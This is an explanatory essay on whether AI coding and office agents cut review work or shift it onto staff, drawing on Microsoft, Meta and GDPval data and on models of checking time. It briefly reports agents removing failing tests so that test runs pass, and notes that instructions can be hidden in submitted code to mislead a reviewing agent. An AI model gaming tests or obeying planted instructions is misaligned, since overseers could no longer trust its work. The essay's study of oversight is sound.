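# Do AI agents reduce review work in organisations or shift it onto staff?

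## How an agent's work reaches the people who check it

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a web browser, a customer database or a code editor. A person gives it the goal but doesn't specify each step. Organisations use agents to write software, answer customers and prepare documents. Someone usually still has to approve what the agent does, check what it produces or take over when it fails. The agent's review burden is the time and attention people spend on these tasks. An agent reduces an organisation's work only if its review burden is smaller than the work the agent removes.

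The trade is easiest to see in software, because programmers were checking each other's work in writing long before agents arrived. A project keeps its code in a shared store called a repository. Someone who wants to change the code submits a pull request, which is a proposed change that colleagues can read, comment on and send back. If they approve, someone merges it, and from then on the change is part of the main code. If they don't, someone closes it. (Meta calls a pull request a "diff" and merging "landing".)

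On January 6, 2026, Stephen Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, used a phone on a cross-country flight to assign known problems to Copilot Coding Agent, a GitHub product that writes a change and submits it as a pull request. By the time the plane landed, the agent had opened nine pull requests in the repository that holds the core of .NET, Microsoft's developer platform. One of them changed 112 files. Toub estimates that changes this complex each need at least 30 to 60 minutes of careful review, so a few hours on a phone created roughly 5 to 9 hours of review for colleagues. A week later, three of the pull requests were still open, although Toub had been asking reviewers to look at them. Seven of the nine were eventually merged.

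Toub estimates that the 112-file clean-up would have taken a couple of hours by hand but gives no total for the nine, so it is unclear whether the team saved more time than it spent reading. Toub saved time on writing, but colleagues had to do the reading.

### Assistants, agents and the move to delegated tasks

An assistant is an AI system that answers or drafts on request while a person does the task. Someone who asks a chatbot for a paragraph, fixes it and pastes it into a letter is checking as they write. With an agent, the person gets back a finished piece of work containing decisions they did not see the agent make. Many workplace studies cover only assistants. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) note in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that much earlier research treated AI as a conversational source of information, advice and text. Findings about assistants may well carry over to agents,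 but each one needs an argument for why it does.

In practice, people sometimes use chatbots for agentic work and agents just for chat. Johnston and colleagues studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, and found that in one week of June 2026 about 60% of exchanges with Codex used an external tool, against 22% of exchanges with ChatGPT. Vendors are also combining chatbots and agents in one interface. Business Today's *ChatGPT could soon do much more than answer questions* describes OpenAI's plan to do so, after a similar move by Anthropic in September 2026.

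The Codex study is still the best single account of how work moved from chat to delegated tasks. Its authors, all employees or paid contractors of OpenAI, had usage data that outsiders lack. Weekly users of Codex grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. Codex generated 99.8% of the combined Codex and ChatGPT output among OpenAI's own workers, 63.3% among users on business plans and 16.5% among users on personal plans, measured in tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. A minority of heavy users generates most of the output. Only 17.3% of business users and fewer than 1% of personal users had used Codex in the previous 28 days.

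The tasks also got longer. In December 2025, 2.1% of sampled personal users sent Codex at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more; by May 2026 the share was 25.6%. A model estimated those times from the text of the requests, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) advises readers to treat the estimates as directional. About two thirds of business users never ran two agents at once in the week examined, whereas nearly 29% of OpenAI's workers ran five or more at once at some point.

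None of this measures review. A token count records how much text an agent generated, but people may read little of it and keep less. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a collection of real coding sessions in which only 44% of the code that agents produced ended up in the developers' saved changes. The trend towards larger tasks still matters for anyone who has to check the results, since eight hours' worth of work takes more checking than an answer to a question. The users are also no longer all programmers. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that knowledge workers make up about a fifth of Codex's more than five million weekly users.

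### Where a person comes in

The earliest point at which a person can check an agent's work is before it takes an action. A system has a human in the loop when a person must approve what it does, or can stop it and take over. Often this takes the form of an approval prompt, a request for permission to take one action. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, gives updating a customer database and making a payment as examples of how agents can affect the world around them. An accounts department might let an agent prepare supplier payments and have a clerk release each one. The framework, published by the Singapore government agency IMDA, recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether the oversight still works. Consumer products also use approval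 prompts. OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, can pay for purchases, but the user confirms every payment, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

A reviewer's rejection does not always stop an agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes advisory review, where the system can record a rejection and go ahead anyway, from an effective gate, where the rejection changes what the system can do next. Even an effective gate depends on someone reading the approval prompt, and people tend to read less carefully as prompts become numerous and routine (approval fatigue).

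More often, a person checks the work after the agent has finished. Code review is the standard business example, and GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* sets out a ten-minute routine for it. The reviewer first assesses the change, then checks whether it weakens the automatic tests, because agents sometimes remove a failing test to make the test run pass. The reviewer then searches for new code that duplicates something already in the repository. The longest step is to pick the most important piece of logic and follow it from input to output. Finally, the reviewer checks security and requires a test that would have failed before the change. The reviewer can't rely on tests alone, because the dangerous errors are in code that passes all of them, such as a missing permission check on a path that no test reaches.

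This checking can take much less time than doing the work. In another case, Toub assigned the agent a bug in an unfamiliar part of .NET's text-matching code that might have taken hours or a day to track down by hand. The agent returned a one-line fix and tests, and the review took five minutes.

There are some cases an agent cannot or should not finish. Handing such a case to a person is called an escalation, and either the software or a person can start it. An AI customer service agent may pass an angry caller to a member of staff, or the caller may insist on one. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR, which examines proposed code changes, many of them from agents, and sends those it classifies as risky to human reviewers. At Microsoft, people usually step in themselves. Toub's team merged 535 of the agent's pull requests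 between May 2025 and March 2026, and developers had added code directly to 280 of them (52%), often because making the fix was quicker than explaining it. Somebody other than the author added code to about 10% of pull requests written by humans.

Rework means correcting or redoing output that was not fit to use. It can happen at any stage, but it takes the most effort after the work has gone out. A mistake that passes review and reaches the people who use the work is called an escaped defect, and repairing it is the last stage at which a person may have to step in. Toub's team had to reverse three of the 535 merged changes. In a milder case, the agent fixed a fault in how .NET decodes a common text format. The fix was correct but covered only the fault as reported. After reviewers merged it, the developer who had reported the fault found variations of it, reopened the issue and submitted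 a further change.

### What can happen to the review work

Some review may disappear when an organisation adopts an agent. RADAR approves certain low-risk changes without a human reading them. A change from an automated source normally has to pass a set of fixed rules, a risk score and an AI reviewer, and it goes to a person if it fails any of these. By the time of the 2026 paper, RADAR had reviewed about 535,000 changes and landed about 332,000. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes, though selecting the safest changes would lower this rate even if RADAR's checking added nothing.

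Sometimes the person who used to do the work now checks the agent's version of it. Toub contributes pull requests to the .NET core both directly and by instructing the agent. The agent wrote 19% of these from May to September 2025 and 77% over the next six months. Toub describes spending minutes sorting issues and reviewing output instead of hours implementing, and contributing more in total. Someone in that position saves time only if reading the code is quicker than writing it, and is well placed to notice if it isn't.

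Review work is harder to notice when it moves to someone else. The evidence here comes from AI assistants, which preceded agents. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied open-source projects owned by Microsoft around June 2021, when GitHub released an early version of Copilot, then a tool for suggesting code. Copilot supported only some programming languages, so they could compare projects in those languages with projects in others. The least active contributors submitted 17.7% more pull requests. Core developers, the experienced people who look after a project, reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer changes of their own. A count of the projects' total output would have shown only a gain. The study doesn't show whether agents have the same effect, but agents make it even easier to submit work that somebody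 else must read.

The remaining possibility is that nobody does the review. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. They found more code with fewer human review comments per line, and far fewer still on code from automated accounts. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Fewer comments per line could partly reflect simpler or wordier code, so the decline doesn't prove that mistakes are getting through. But if people have stopped reading code that still contains mistakes, staff will have to fix the defects later instead of catching them in review.

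These outcomes can easily occur together. A company might waive review for half of an agent's output and assign the rest to two senior people, who then start skimming it.

### What an organisation can measure

Hands-on review time is the time a person spends reviewing. Elapsed review time runs from submission to decision, and most of it may be waiting. In a post about its own code review, Meta (2022) described tracking versions of both. "Time In Review" measures how long a change waits for a reviewer to act, and "Eyeball Time" measures how long reviewers spend looking at it. In early 2021, the median wait was a few hours, but the slowest quarter of changes waited as much as a day. Meta cut the average wait by 7% with a bot that reminded reviewers about stale changes, though reminders don't reduce the time it takes to read a change.

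Meta wanted to reduce the time changes spent waiting for review. It also tracked how long reviewers spent looking at them, in case that fell too, because reviewers who hurry may approve changes without reading them. A drop in looking time could mean either that better tools have made changes easier to understand or that reviewers are not trying to understand them.

Both measures of time also leave out the author's work. *Beyond Code Generation* cites a figure that authors at Google spend an average of about 60 minutes actively working on each change between sending it for review and submitting it. An organisation that times only its reviewers would not count this work.

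Counting items has a different weakness because items change size. At Meta, the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and the lines of code in each change that a human landed rose by 106%. If both figures describe the same body of work, each developer produced about three times as much code for someone to check, while the number of changes rose by only half. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. At Microsoft, a count of merged pull requests would leave out the 253 agent pull requests that the team closed, though someone had to read many of them first.

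Suppose reviewers find 8 of every 10 mistakes. If an agent doubles the volume of work and everything else stays the same, they find 16 of 20. They catch twice as many errors, which looks like better reviewing, but the number they miss also doubles, from 2 to 4. For the same reason, it is hard to interpret Toub's finding that the agent's merged pull requests drew a median of 10 comments, against 7 for those by people. The reviewers may have been more careful, or there may have been more to object to.

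Errors that get past review are the hardest to count because they go unnoticed until someone runs into them. Toub reports that three of the agent's 535 merged changes were reversed, or 0.6%, compared with 0.8% of all other merged changes, a difference too small to mean anything. The count stopped on March 22, 2026, and 59% of the agent's pull requests dated from January 2026 or later, so errors in most of its work had had less than three months to surface.

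## Three views of what agents do to review work

A low count of reversed changes, like the one at Microsoft, could mean that an agent's code needs little checking, that colleagues spend many hours fixing it first, or that it still contains mistakes nobody has run into. These readings correspond to three views in the wider debate, which are that agents reduce review work, that they shift it onto staff, and that review stops while the organisation still records it as done.

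### Agents reduce review work

The fullest case that agents reduce review work comes from software. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents should take over most of the checking programmers now do of each other's code. It starts with the drawbacks of human review. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours reviewing colleagues' code, a figure Monperrus takes from a 2018 case study of Google. In a team of 20, that equals the working time of two or three people. Programmers often wait more than a day for comments on their code, and some newcomers abandon a project after harsh ones.

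Teams review code to find defects, keep the code consistent, spread knowledge and let everyone know what is changing. Monperrus thinks people are poor at finding defects. Earlier research found that review comments mostly concern style, small improvements and questions about intent, and one study at Microsoft concluded that reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors of logic. An agent can read the whole file, the tests and the history of every function a change touches, then write a fix and run the tests itself, for every change and at any hour. It can also write explanations for the rest of the team, though Monperrus grants that teams may lose informal conversations and need mentoring to replace them.

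After an agent has checked a change, human review is useful only for catching defects the agent missed. Suppose the agent finds 80 of 100 defects and a human finds half of the rest, which is 10 more. If a better agent finds 96, the human finds only 2 more in the same hours of reading. Monperrus holds that the cost of human review already exceeds its benefit for routine changes.

The paper doesn't measure either side of that comparison. The number of defects is also only part of the benefit, since the two a human would still find could be the most expensive of the hundred. The two studies Monperrus cites for the quality of AI reviewers date from 2022 and 2023, before today's coding agents, so they are weak evidence of how well current agents review code.

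Monperrus also rejects the usual compromise, in which an agent writes the code and a person must approve it. Agents produce more code than people can read, so the queue grows and reviewers start approving whatever looks right and passes the tests. The organisation then loses the agents' speed without gaining any assurance. Monperrus would have a second, independent agent review the code and call in a person when it is uncertain or the change is risky. This would leave people with much less review work, though they would still decide on new architecture and on regulated code, where the law may require a named person to answer for the decision.

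Adopters give more practical reasons. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used language models to sort the arguments in a sample of 3,100 articles and Reddit threads about code review, then built a theory from the results. Supporters of automated review like getting comments within minutes of submitting a change. They also want software to clear routine changes so that people can focus on the ones that matter. Some of these accounts come from vendors, and the researchers treat the whole collection as opinion, not as a record of what happened.

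Outside software, the appeal of agents is usually that they take the routine cases while staff do more valuable work. IKEA is a popular example. Social Europe's *AI Didn’t Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking* describes IKEA's customer service bot, which by summer 2026 was handling nearly three quarters of the customers who used it. IKEA retrained its 8,500 call-centre workers to take the hard cases and sell interior design by video.

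The most serious objection to replacing human reviewers is that an AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the AI author. Two reviewers who each miss one defect in five will both miss only one in 25 if their misses are unrelated, but the second adds nothing if they always miss the same defects. Monperrus raises this problem and suggests that organisations use several agents built on different models, require them to agree, and add specialised models for security. This works only to the extent that different models miss different defects, which the paper does not establish. Monperrus also concedes that there is no complete defence against people hiding instructions to the reviewing agent in the code they submit.

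### Agents shift the work onto staff

The argument that agents shift review work onto staff has three premises. Agents make work easy to produce, judging that work still takes effort, and a person remains responsible for it despite no longer controlling how it gets done. Researchers who studied automated factories and cockpits made much the same argument decades before language models.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer controlled the process and a human operator stood by. Designers who thought operators unreliable automated everything they could. This left operators with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that the designers could not automate and had done little to support. The main tasks were watching the system and taking over if it failed.

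Taking over from the computer is hard because skills fade without practice. A formerly expert operator who has spent months watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner. The operator also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. Before automation, operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get that feel. The computer usually hands over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when the job requires more skill than normal.

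Watching is no easier, because even motivated people cannot keep looking for a rare event for more than about half an hour, according to experiments Bainbridge cites. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The difficulty is deeper if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator. The operator can't check each decision in real time and can only judge whether it seems acceptable. In one study Bainbridge describes, performance got worse with computer help because operators kept making the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

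The half-hour limit matters for someone who watches an AI agent live or answers its approval prompts all day. It matters less for a lawyer who can read an agent's draft the next morning, and Bainbridge notes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not short of time. The loss of skill could affect both kinds of reviewer.

Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), added the problem of responsibility. Woods imagined an expert system, an early form of AI, whose user feeds it data and then accepts or rejects the solution it recommends. The user is responsible for the outcome and has the authority, at least in principle, to overrule the machine. But if the penalty for wrongly overruling it is too high, the user will accept everything. Other users will look for reasons to reject everything. Woods called this a double bind of responsibility and authority. People who refer a problem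 to a human specialist generally avoid this bind because they hand over both the authority and the responsibility.

A user could instead solve the problem independently and compare the answers, but then the machine has saved no work. Finishing a job that a machine has left half done can take just as much work. Woods quotes a description of a program that lays out a computer chip but leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer who has to connect them does not know why the program put the parts where it did, and must think through the whole layout from scratch. Somebody who takes over a long task from an AI agent can be in the same position.

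In 2026 the argument returned under the name "verification burden". Feigh, an aerospace engineering professor at Georgia Tech, uses the term in *Quand gagner du temps avec l’IA coûte en réalité plus d’efforts* (2026) for the time and mental energy people spend working out whether an AI system's answer is accurate and suitable. Feigh describes an executive assistant who uses AI to draft itineraries and briefing notes, and who has found enough problems in the drafts to set aside time to check them thoroughly. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) distinguishes this burden from the "verification bottleneck", the point at which an organisation's capacity to check limits how much it can produce.

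The economist Carl Benedikt Frey calls the work of checking AI output a "verification tax" in Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). He thinks it applies wherever somebody is accountable for the result, as in medicine or regulated finance, because every AI output there is a draft that needs checking. Missed errors are more serious with agents, which can move money or delete a database, than with a chatbot that invents an annoying paragraph.

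Review work can also involve more than reading the finished product. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) divides the oversight of agents into auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time and steering.

Interviews support the link between responsibility and effort. A developer quoted in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) says they have to work harder with AI, reading the results line by line because "I'm accountable for it". *The Illusion of Relief* (2026) found that people in software organisations felt relief while producing work, but also new effort in giving the AI context, checking its output and fitting it into the rest of the project. These accounts describe how work feels and don't show that the new effort is larger than the old.

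Many office tasks, like sudokus, take less time to check than to do. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* itself makes an exception for software engineering, on the grounds that automated tests handle the verification. Survey evidence is also consistent with a net saving. Semafor's *Time well spent?* (2026) reports a study by the software company Workday in which most people said AI saved them one to seven hours a week. Nearly 40% of the time saved was lost to rework, which left more than half.

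Frey replies that the balance depends on the task. AI speeds up work where errors do little harm and outputs are easy to test. Where mistakes can do serious harm and answers are hard to check, most of the effort moves to certifying the answers. Some of that effort remains even when outputs can be tested, as GitHub's advice to reviewers shows.

Bainbridge also worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Frey makes the same point about firms that hire and train fewer junior lawyers and analysts. If they are right, checking may be quick today because the people doing it learned by doing the work themselves, and it will become slower or worse as those people retire.

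### Review stops while its records continue

Staff carry a verification burden only if they actually check the agents' work. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth distinguishes this burden, where people have too much to check, from "vigilance atrophy", where they have too little to keep them alert. Hallsworth points out that both problems can affect the same person on the same day and that they call for almost opposite remedies.

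The change from one to the other can happen because a tool gets better. The *Social Europe* essay on checking describes a hypothetical editor who reads AI-written summaries all day and finds nothing wrong for a month. The editor keeps opening them but reads less and less closely, and so is unprepared for the one in a thousand that contains a mistake. Norwegian newspapers have a reason to employ editors to check AI summaries. In 2023, VG published one saying that the footballer Erling Haaland had been shot, when he had posed for a photographer.

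A large volume of work, like a low error rate, can make reviewers less careful. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents working faster than people can follow. Reviewers begin to trust the output too readily and develop approval fatigue, and this can go on long before a failure reveals it. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code, reviewers approved more and wrote fewer detailed comments as they gained experience.

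*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects these problems to Bainbridge and argues that "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent's user has to pursue their own goal, follow a long stream of actions and judge each permission request as an expert would. The more of the task they delegate, the less they practise the thinking that oversight requires.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on signs of user approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which make careful review even less likely. The researchers present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened in any particular product.

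The organisation's records may not show how thorough a review was, because a log entry reading "approved" looks the same whether the reviewer spent an hour or two seconds. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for supervision that exists only in appearance because the reviewer has no practical capacity for independent judgement. The reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence or any real power to stop anything. Managers who look at the log will see that review takes less time than before and may conclude that agents have reduced the burden.

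The problems appear later, as errors and as confusion about who is to blame. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) analyses the case of a loan-servicing agent that froze customers' accounts. The person who approved the freezes was reviewing 300 proposals a day, which allows 96 seconds for each over eight hours without a break. The book uses the term "moral crumple zone", which Elish used in 2019 for a person whose role in a system is to absorb the blame for a failure they had neither the authority nor the information to prevent. European data protection law holds the organisation accountable whoever clicked "approve", so the approvals don't protect the company and are instead evidence that its oversight failed.

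Monperrus agrees with much of this. *The End of Code Review* also predicts that people will approve agents' code without checking it carefully, and concludes that organisations should stop requiring them to read it. Mitchell and colleagues instead want to make human oversight more effective. They argue that an agent can act in too many ways for anyone to test them all in advance, so somebody has to be able to step in while it is running. They recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and planted errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention. All of these take staff time, so following the advice would probably increase an organisation's measured review burden.

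Agarwal and colleagues found that people reviewed more of the agents' work over time in public GitHub projects, which is evidence against the claim that review is dying out. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent pull requests that projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards about 14%, the usual rate for pull requests written by people. Rising approval rates do not necessarily mean that people are reviewing less carefully. Kasneci and Kasneci accept that reviewers may approve most outputs unchanged because the model is good.

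They propose testing whether reviewers can detect errors and change outcomes, because the fact that a review took place doesn't show that they can do either. Agarwal and colleagues' data also raise doubt about how independent the reviews were, because for 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work.

Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to form good habits. That is plausible, but the GitHub figures suggest that some projects did adopt stricter habits within a year.

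### Where the views make different predictions

Research on oversight has not yet settled much of this. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most of this research is conceptual or uses controlled studies with artificial checking tasks. But the views disagree about facts, and the answers to five questions would distinguish between them.

| Question | If agents reduce review work | If agents shift it onto staff | If review stops in practice |
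|---|---|---|---|
| Do workers gain time once checking is counted? | Yes | Less than they think, and sometimes none | Yes at first, until errors need repair |
| Do review queues grow? | Only where people still have to read everything | Yes, because output grows faster than the capacity to judge it | Not for long, because reviewers speed up |
| Do human approvals catch errors? | They add little once software has checked | Yes, if people put in the time | Fewer as approvals become routine |
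| Can software do the checking? | Yes, for most routine work | Mainly where tests can settle what is correct | Perhaps, but people may stop checking the software too |
| Who does the work that remains? | A few people, on risky or unusual cases | Whoever is accountable, often experienced staff | Nobody until a failure, and then whoever signed |

An organisation cannot tell the first column from the last by time savings alone, because a fall in reviewing time is as ambiguous here as it was at Meta. It needs to know how many errors get through as well. Queue lengths are also ambiguous, because they depend on policy. Practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' collection expect shorter waits where people approve only the important changes and longer ones where they must approve everything.

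Who reviews agents' code depends partly on definitions. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, agents' pull requests looked more independently reviewed than people's when the developer who had started the agent was counted as a reviewer. They looked less independently reviewed when that developer was counted as the author, since the developer was then checking their own work.

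## When checking takes less time than doing the work

Whether an agent saves an organisation time depends on how often it makes mistakes, how quickly a reviewer can find them and how much harm they do if missed. If one in ten of an agent's meeting summaries contains a small mistake, a team may do best to use them unchecked. The same error rate in supplier payments could easily cost more than the agent saves. Researchers have modelled this trade-off mathematically. Their models simplify a great deal and rest on little evidence about people, but they show what an organisation would have to measure.

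### The limit on speed

Suppose a task takes H minutes by hand. With an agent, a person spends P minutes specifying the task, L minutes waiting and V minutes checking the result. The agent can't make the job more than H/(P + L + V) times faster, even if it never makes a mistake. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the part of a job that a tool can't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get.

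Toub's 112-file clean-up at Microsoft would have taken a couple of hours by hand and needed at least 30 to 60 minutes of review, so the agent could make it at most two to four times faster. The limit is much higher for the bug that took five minutes to review. It would be 36 times faster if tracking the bug down by hand had taken three hours. Waiting matters less for people who do something else while the agent runs, so their limit is closer to H/(P + V).

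The best-known attempt to measure this is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations. For 220 of them, experts compared AI models' output with a human professional's without being told which was which. The professionals estimated that these tasks took them 404 minutes on average. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, took about four and a half minutes, 90 times faster.

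The researchers then calculated how long a task would take if an expert reviewed every output and redid the unsatisfactory ones from scratch. Experts had taken an average of 109 minutes to assess an output the first time they graded a task. GPT-5's win rate against the professionals was 39%, so the researchers assumed that the expert would have to redo the other 61%. On average, GPT-5 takes 4.5 minutes to produce an output and an expert takes 404 minutes to do the task alone. The average task with review therefore takes 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 minutes, or about 360, which makes the expert 1.12 times faster than working alone. If the expert instead keeps asking GPT-5 for new attempts until one is good enough, the expert is 1.39 times faster. With GPT-4o, an older model that won 12.5% of the time, the expert would be slower than without AI.

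In this calculation, an expert saves time only if the share of usable outputs is higher than the ratio of waiting and reviewing time to the time the task takes by hand. For GPT-5, that threshold is 113.5/404, or 28%.

The calculation assumes that the expert redoes every output judged worse than a professional's, but such an output can still be usable. When other experts rated these outputs from GPT-5, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert had to redo only that 29%, the speedup would be roughly 2.2 times. Lijo prefers a range, from 1.12 if the expert redoes every losing output to 3.56 if fixing them takes no time.

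In other respects the calculation favours AI. It includes no time for specifying the task, because the prompts already contained all the necessary context. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened them. The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every bad output, and Patwardhan and colleagues point out that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

Newer models produce usable work far more often. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports 70.9% on the same test, counting ties, against 38.8% for GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9%. Neither announcement gives a new figure for the speedup after review, but putting 84.9% into the 2025 formula gives a speedup of about 2.3 if nothing else has changed. Review would then take more than 60% of the time still spent on the task. The speedup could be lower, because newer models may work for longer. OpenAI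 described GPT-5.2 as more than 11 times faster than the experts, which allows up to 37 minutes per task. If GPT-5.5 took that long and the expert waited for it to finish, the speedup would be just under 2. Unless review became faster, the speedup could not exceed 3.7 even if the model worked instantly and made no mistakes.

OpenAI has since moved to a second version of GDPval with longer assignments. For that version, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports only gains over earlier models, and those gains can't be used in the formula.

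Agents succeed much less often on tasks where they have to find the context themselves. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a November 2026 test by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which the best agent completed 12% of long assignments in simulated workplaces. If reviewing such work took as large a share of the time as it did in GDPval, an expert who checked everything would lose time. Agents succeed more often on research tasks at OpenAI. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, by October 2026 agents there were finishing, without human intervention, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

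### What an escaped defect has to cost

A speedup doesn't show whether the finished work contains more mistakes. Lijo, an independent researcher, imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft of a one-page financial brief that would take 90 minutes to write without AI. The first checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst appears to have saved an extra 28 minutes, but the two wrong figures are still in the brief and somebody will have to deal with them later.

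Lijo therefore wants studies to report both the share of working time saved and the change in escaped defects, which is the percentage of finished work that contains a defect with AI minus the percentage without it. To measure that change, an auditor has to examine both kinds of work without knowing which involved AI. Studies also have to time workers rather than ask them how fast they were, since developers in an experiment by the research organisation METR misjudged their own speedup by about 40 percentage points.

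When AI speeds up work but adds defects, it saves time overall only if the defects take up less time than the AI saves. Lijo calculates the break-even defect cost, the time lost per defect at which the two effects cancel out, by dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra defects per task.

Suppose an agent saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks. It saves 1,800 minutes over a hundred tasks, so the organisation breaks even if each extra defect takes 600 minutes to sort out. If each takes 200 minutes, the organisation still saves 12 minutes per task. If each takes 1,000 minutes, the organisation loses 12 minutes per task, although the people using the agent still finish each task 18 minutes sooner.

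The accuracy of this result depends on how many defects the audit finds. If the auditor finds only half of the defects in each kind of work, the true difference is six per hundred and the break-even point is 300 minutes, not 600. An organisation that relied on the higher figure could keep using an agent that was losing it time.

Lijo applies the measure to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, first published in 2023, in which consultants used GPT-4 as an assistant. The researchers deliberately chose a task that the model handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and got the answer right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time. They saved 6.8 minutes but gave about 14 more wrong answers per hundred, so the break-even point is 49 minutes. Using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if someone could notice and undo a wrong answer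 within that time, which is not much longer than the whole task took without AI.

### How much checking is worth doing

Lijo also models how long a reviewer should spend on each draft. In the model, the AI's draft contains a defect with probability q. If it does, the reviewer takes κ minutes on average to find the defect, and each further minute of searching has the same chance of success. The chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). When κ is 5, a reviewer finds 63% of defects within five minutes and 86% within ten. A defect that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair, and one that escapes causes a larger loss of time, c.

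The first minute of checking has a chance of roughly q/κ of finding a defect, and finding one saves c − R minutes. On average, that minute saves more time than it takes when q is above κ/(c − R). If finding a defect takes five minutes on average (κ), repairing it takes ten (R) and missing it wastes ten hours (c), the threshold is 5/590, or 0.85%. A reviewer should check drafts from an AI that errs more often than that and accept drafts from one that errs less often.

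If the error rate, q, is above the threshold, the reviewer should keep checking until another minute is no longer worthwhile, because each minute without finding a defect makes it less likely that the draft has one. The best checking time is κ ln(q/threshold). With the same numbers, this is about 12 minutes per draft if the error rate is 10%, and less than one minute if it is 1%.

In both cases, 0.85% of the finished drafts still contain a defect. As the AI improves, a sensible reviewer spends less time checking, so quality doesn't improve until the error rate falls below the threshold. Making defects easier to find does improve quality. If good tests or clear references to sources halved the average time needed to find a defect to two and a half minutes, the share of finished drafts with a defect would also halve, and the checking time at a 10% error rate would fall from 12 minutes to 8.

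This assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate. The table applies Lijo's formulas to two reviewers of an AI whose true error rate is 10%. One reviewer knows the true rate, and the other thinks it is 1%.

| Per draft | Reviewer who believes 10% | Reviewer who believes 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes checking | 12.3 | 0.8 |
| Average minutes repairing | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Drafts that go out with a defect | 0.85% | 8.5% |
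| Average cost of escaped defects, in minutes | 5.1 | 50.8 |
| Total minutes | 18.3 | 51.8 |

The overtrusting reviewer appears to save about 12 minutes on each draft but adds over 33 minutes to the organisation's work. If another department has to deal with the missed defects, the reviewer's manager may see only the 12 minutes saved. Distrust wastes much less time, about seven minutes per draft for a reviewer who thinks the AI errs ten times as often as it does.

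Some of these results assume that every minute of checking is equally likely to turn up a defect. In practice, a reviewer may find the obvious defects early and be left with the hard ones, or may need time to understand the work before finding any. When Lijo tried detection curves of both kinds, the formula for checking time no longer held, and the share of defects that escaped changed with the AI's error rate. In all 12 comparisons, however, the overtrusting reviewer was still at least as fast and let at least as many defects through, and Lijo proves that this holds for any detection curve.

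The share of finished drafts that contain a defect also stops being constant if there are defects a reviewer will never find, for example because they lack the expertise. If one defect in five is of this kind, about 2.8% of finished drafts would contain a defect at a 10% error rate, compared with 1.8% at a 5% error rate. A more accurate AI would then reduce defects as well as speed up the work.

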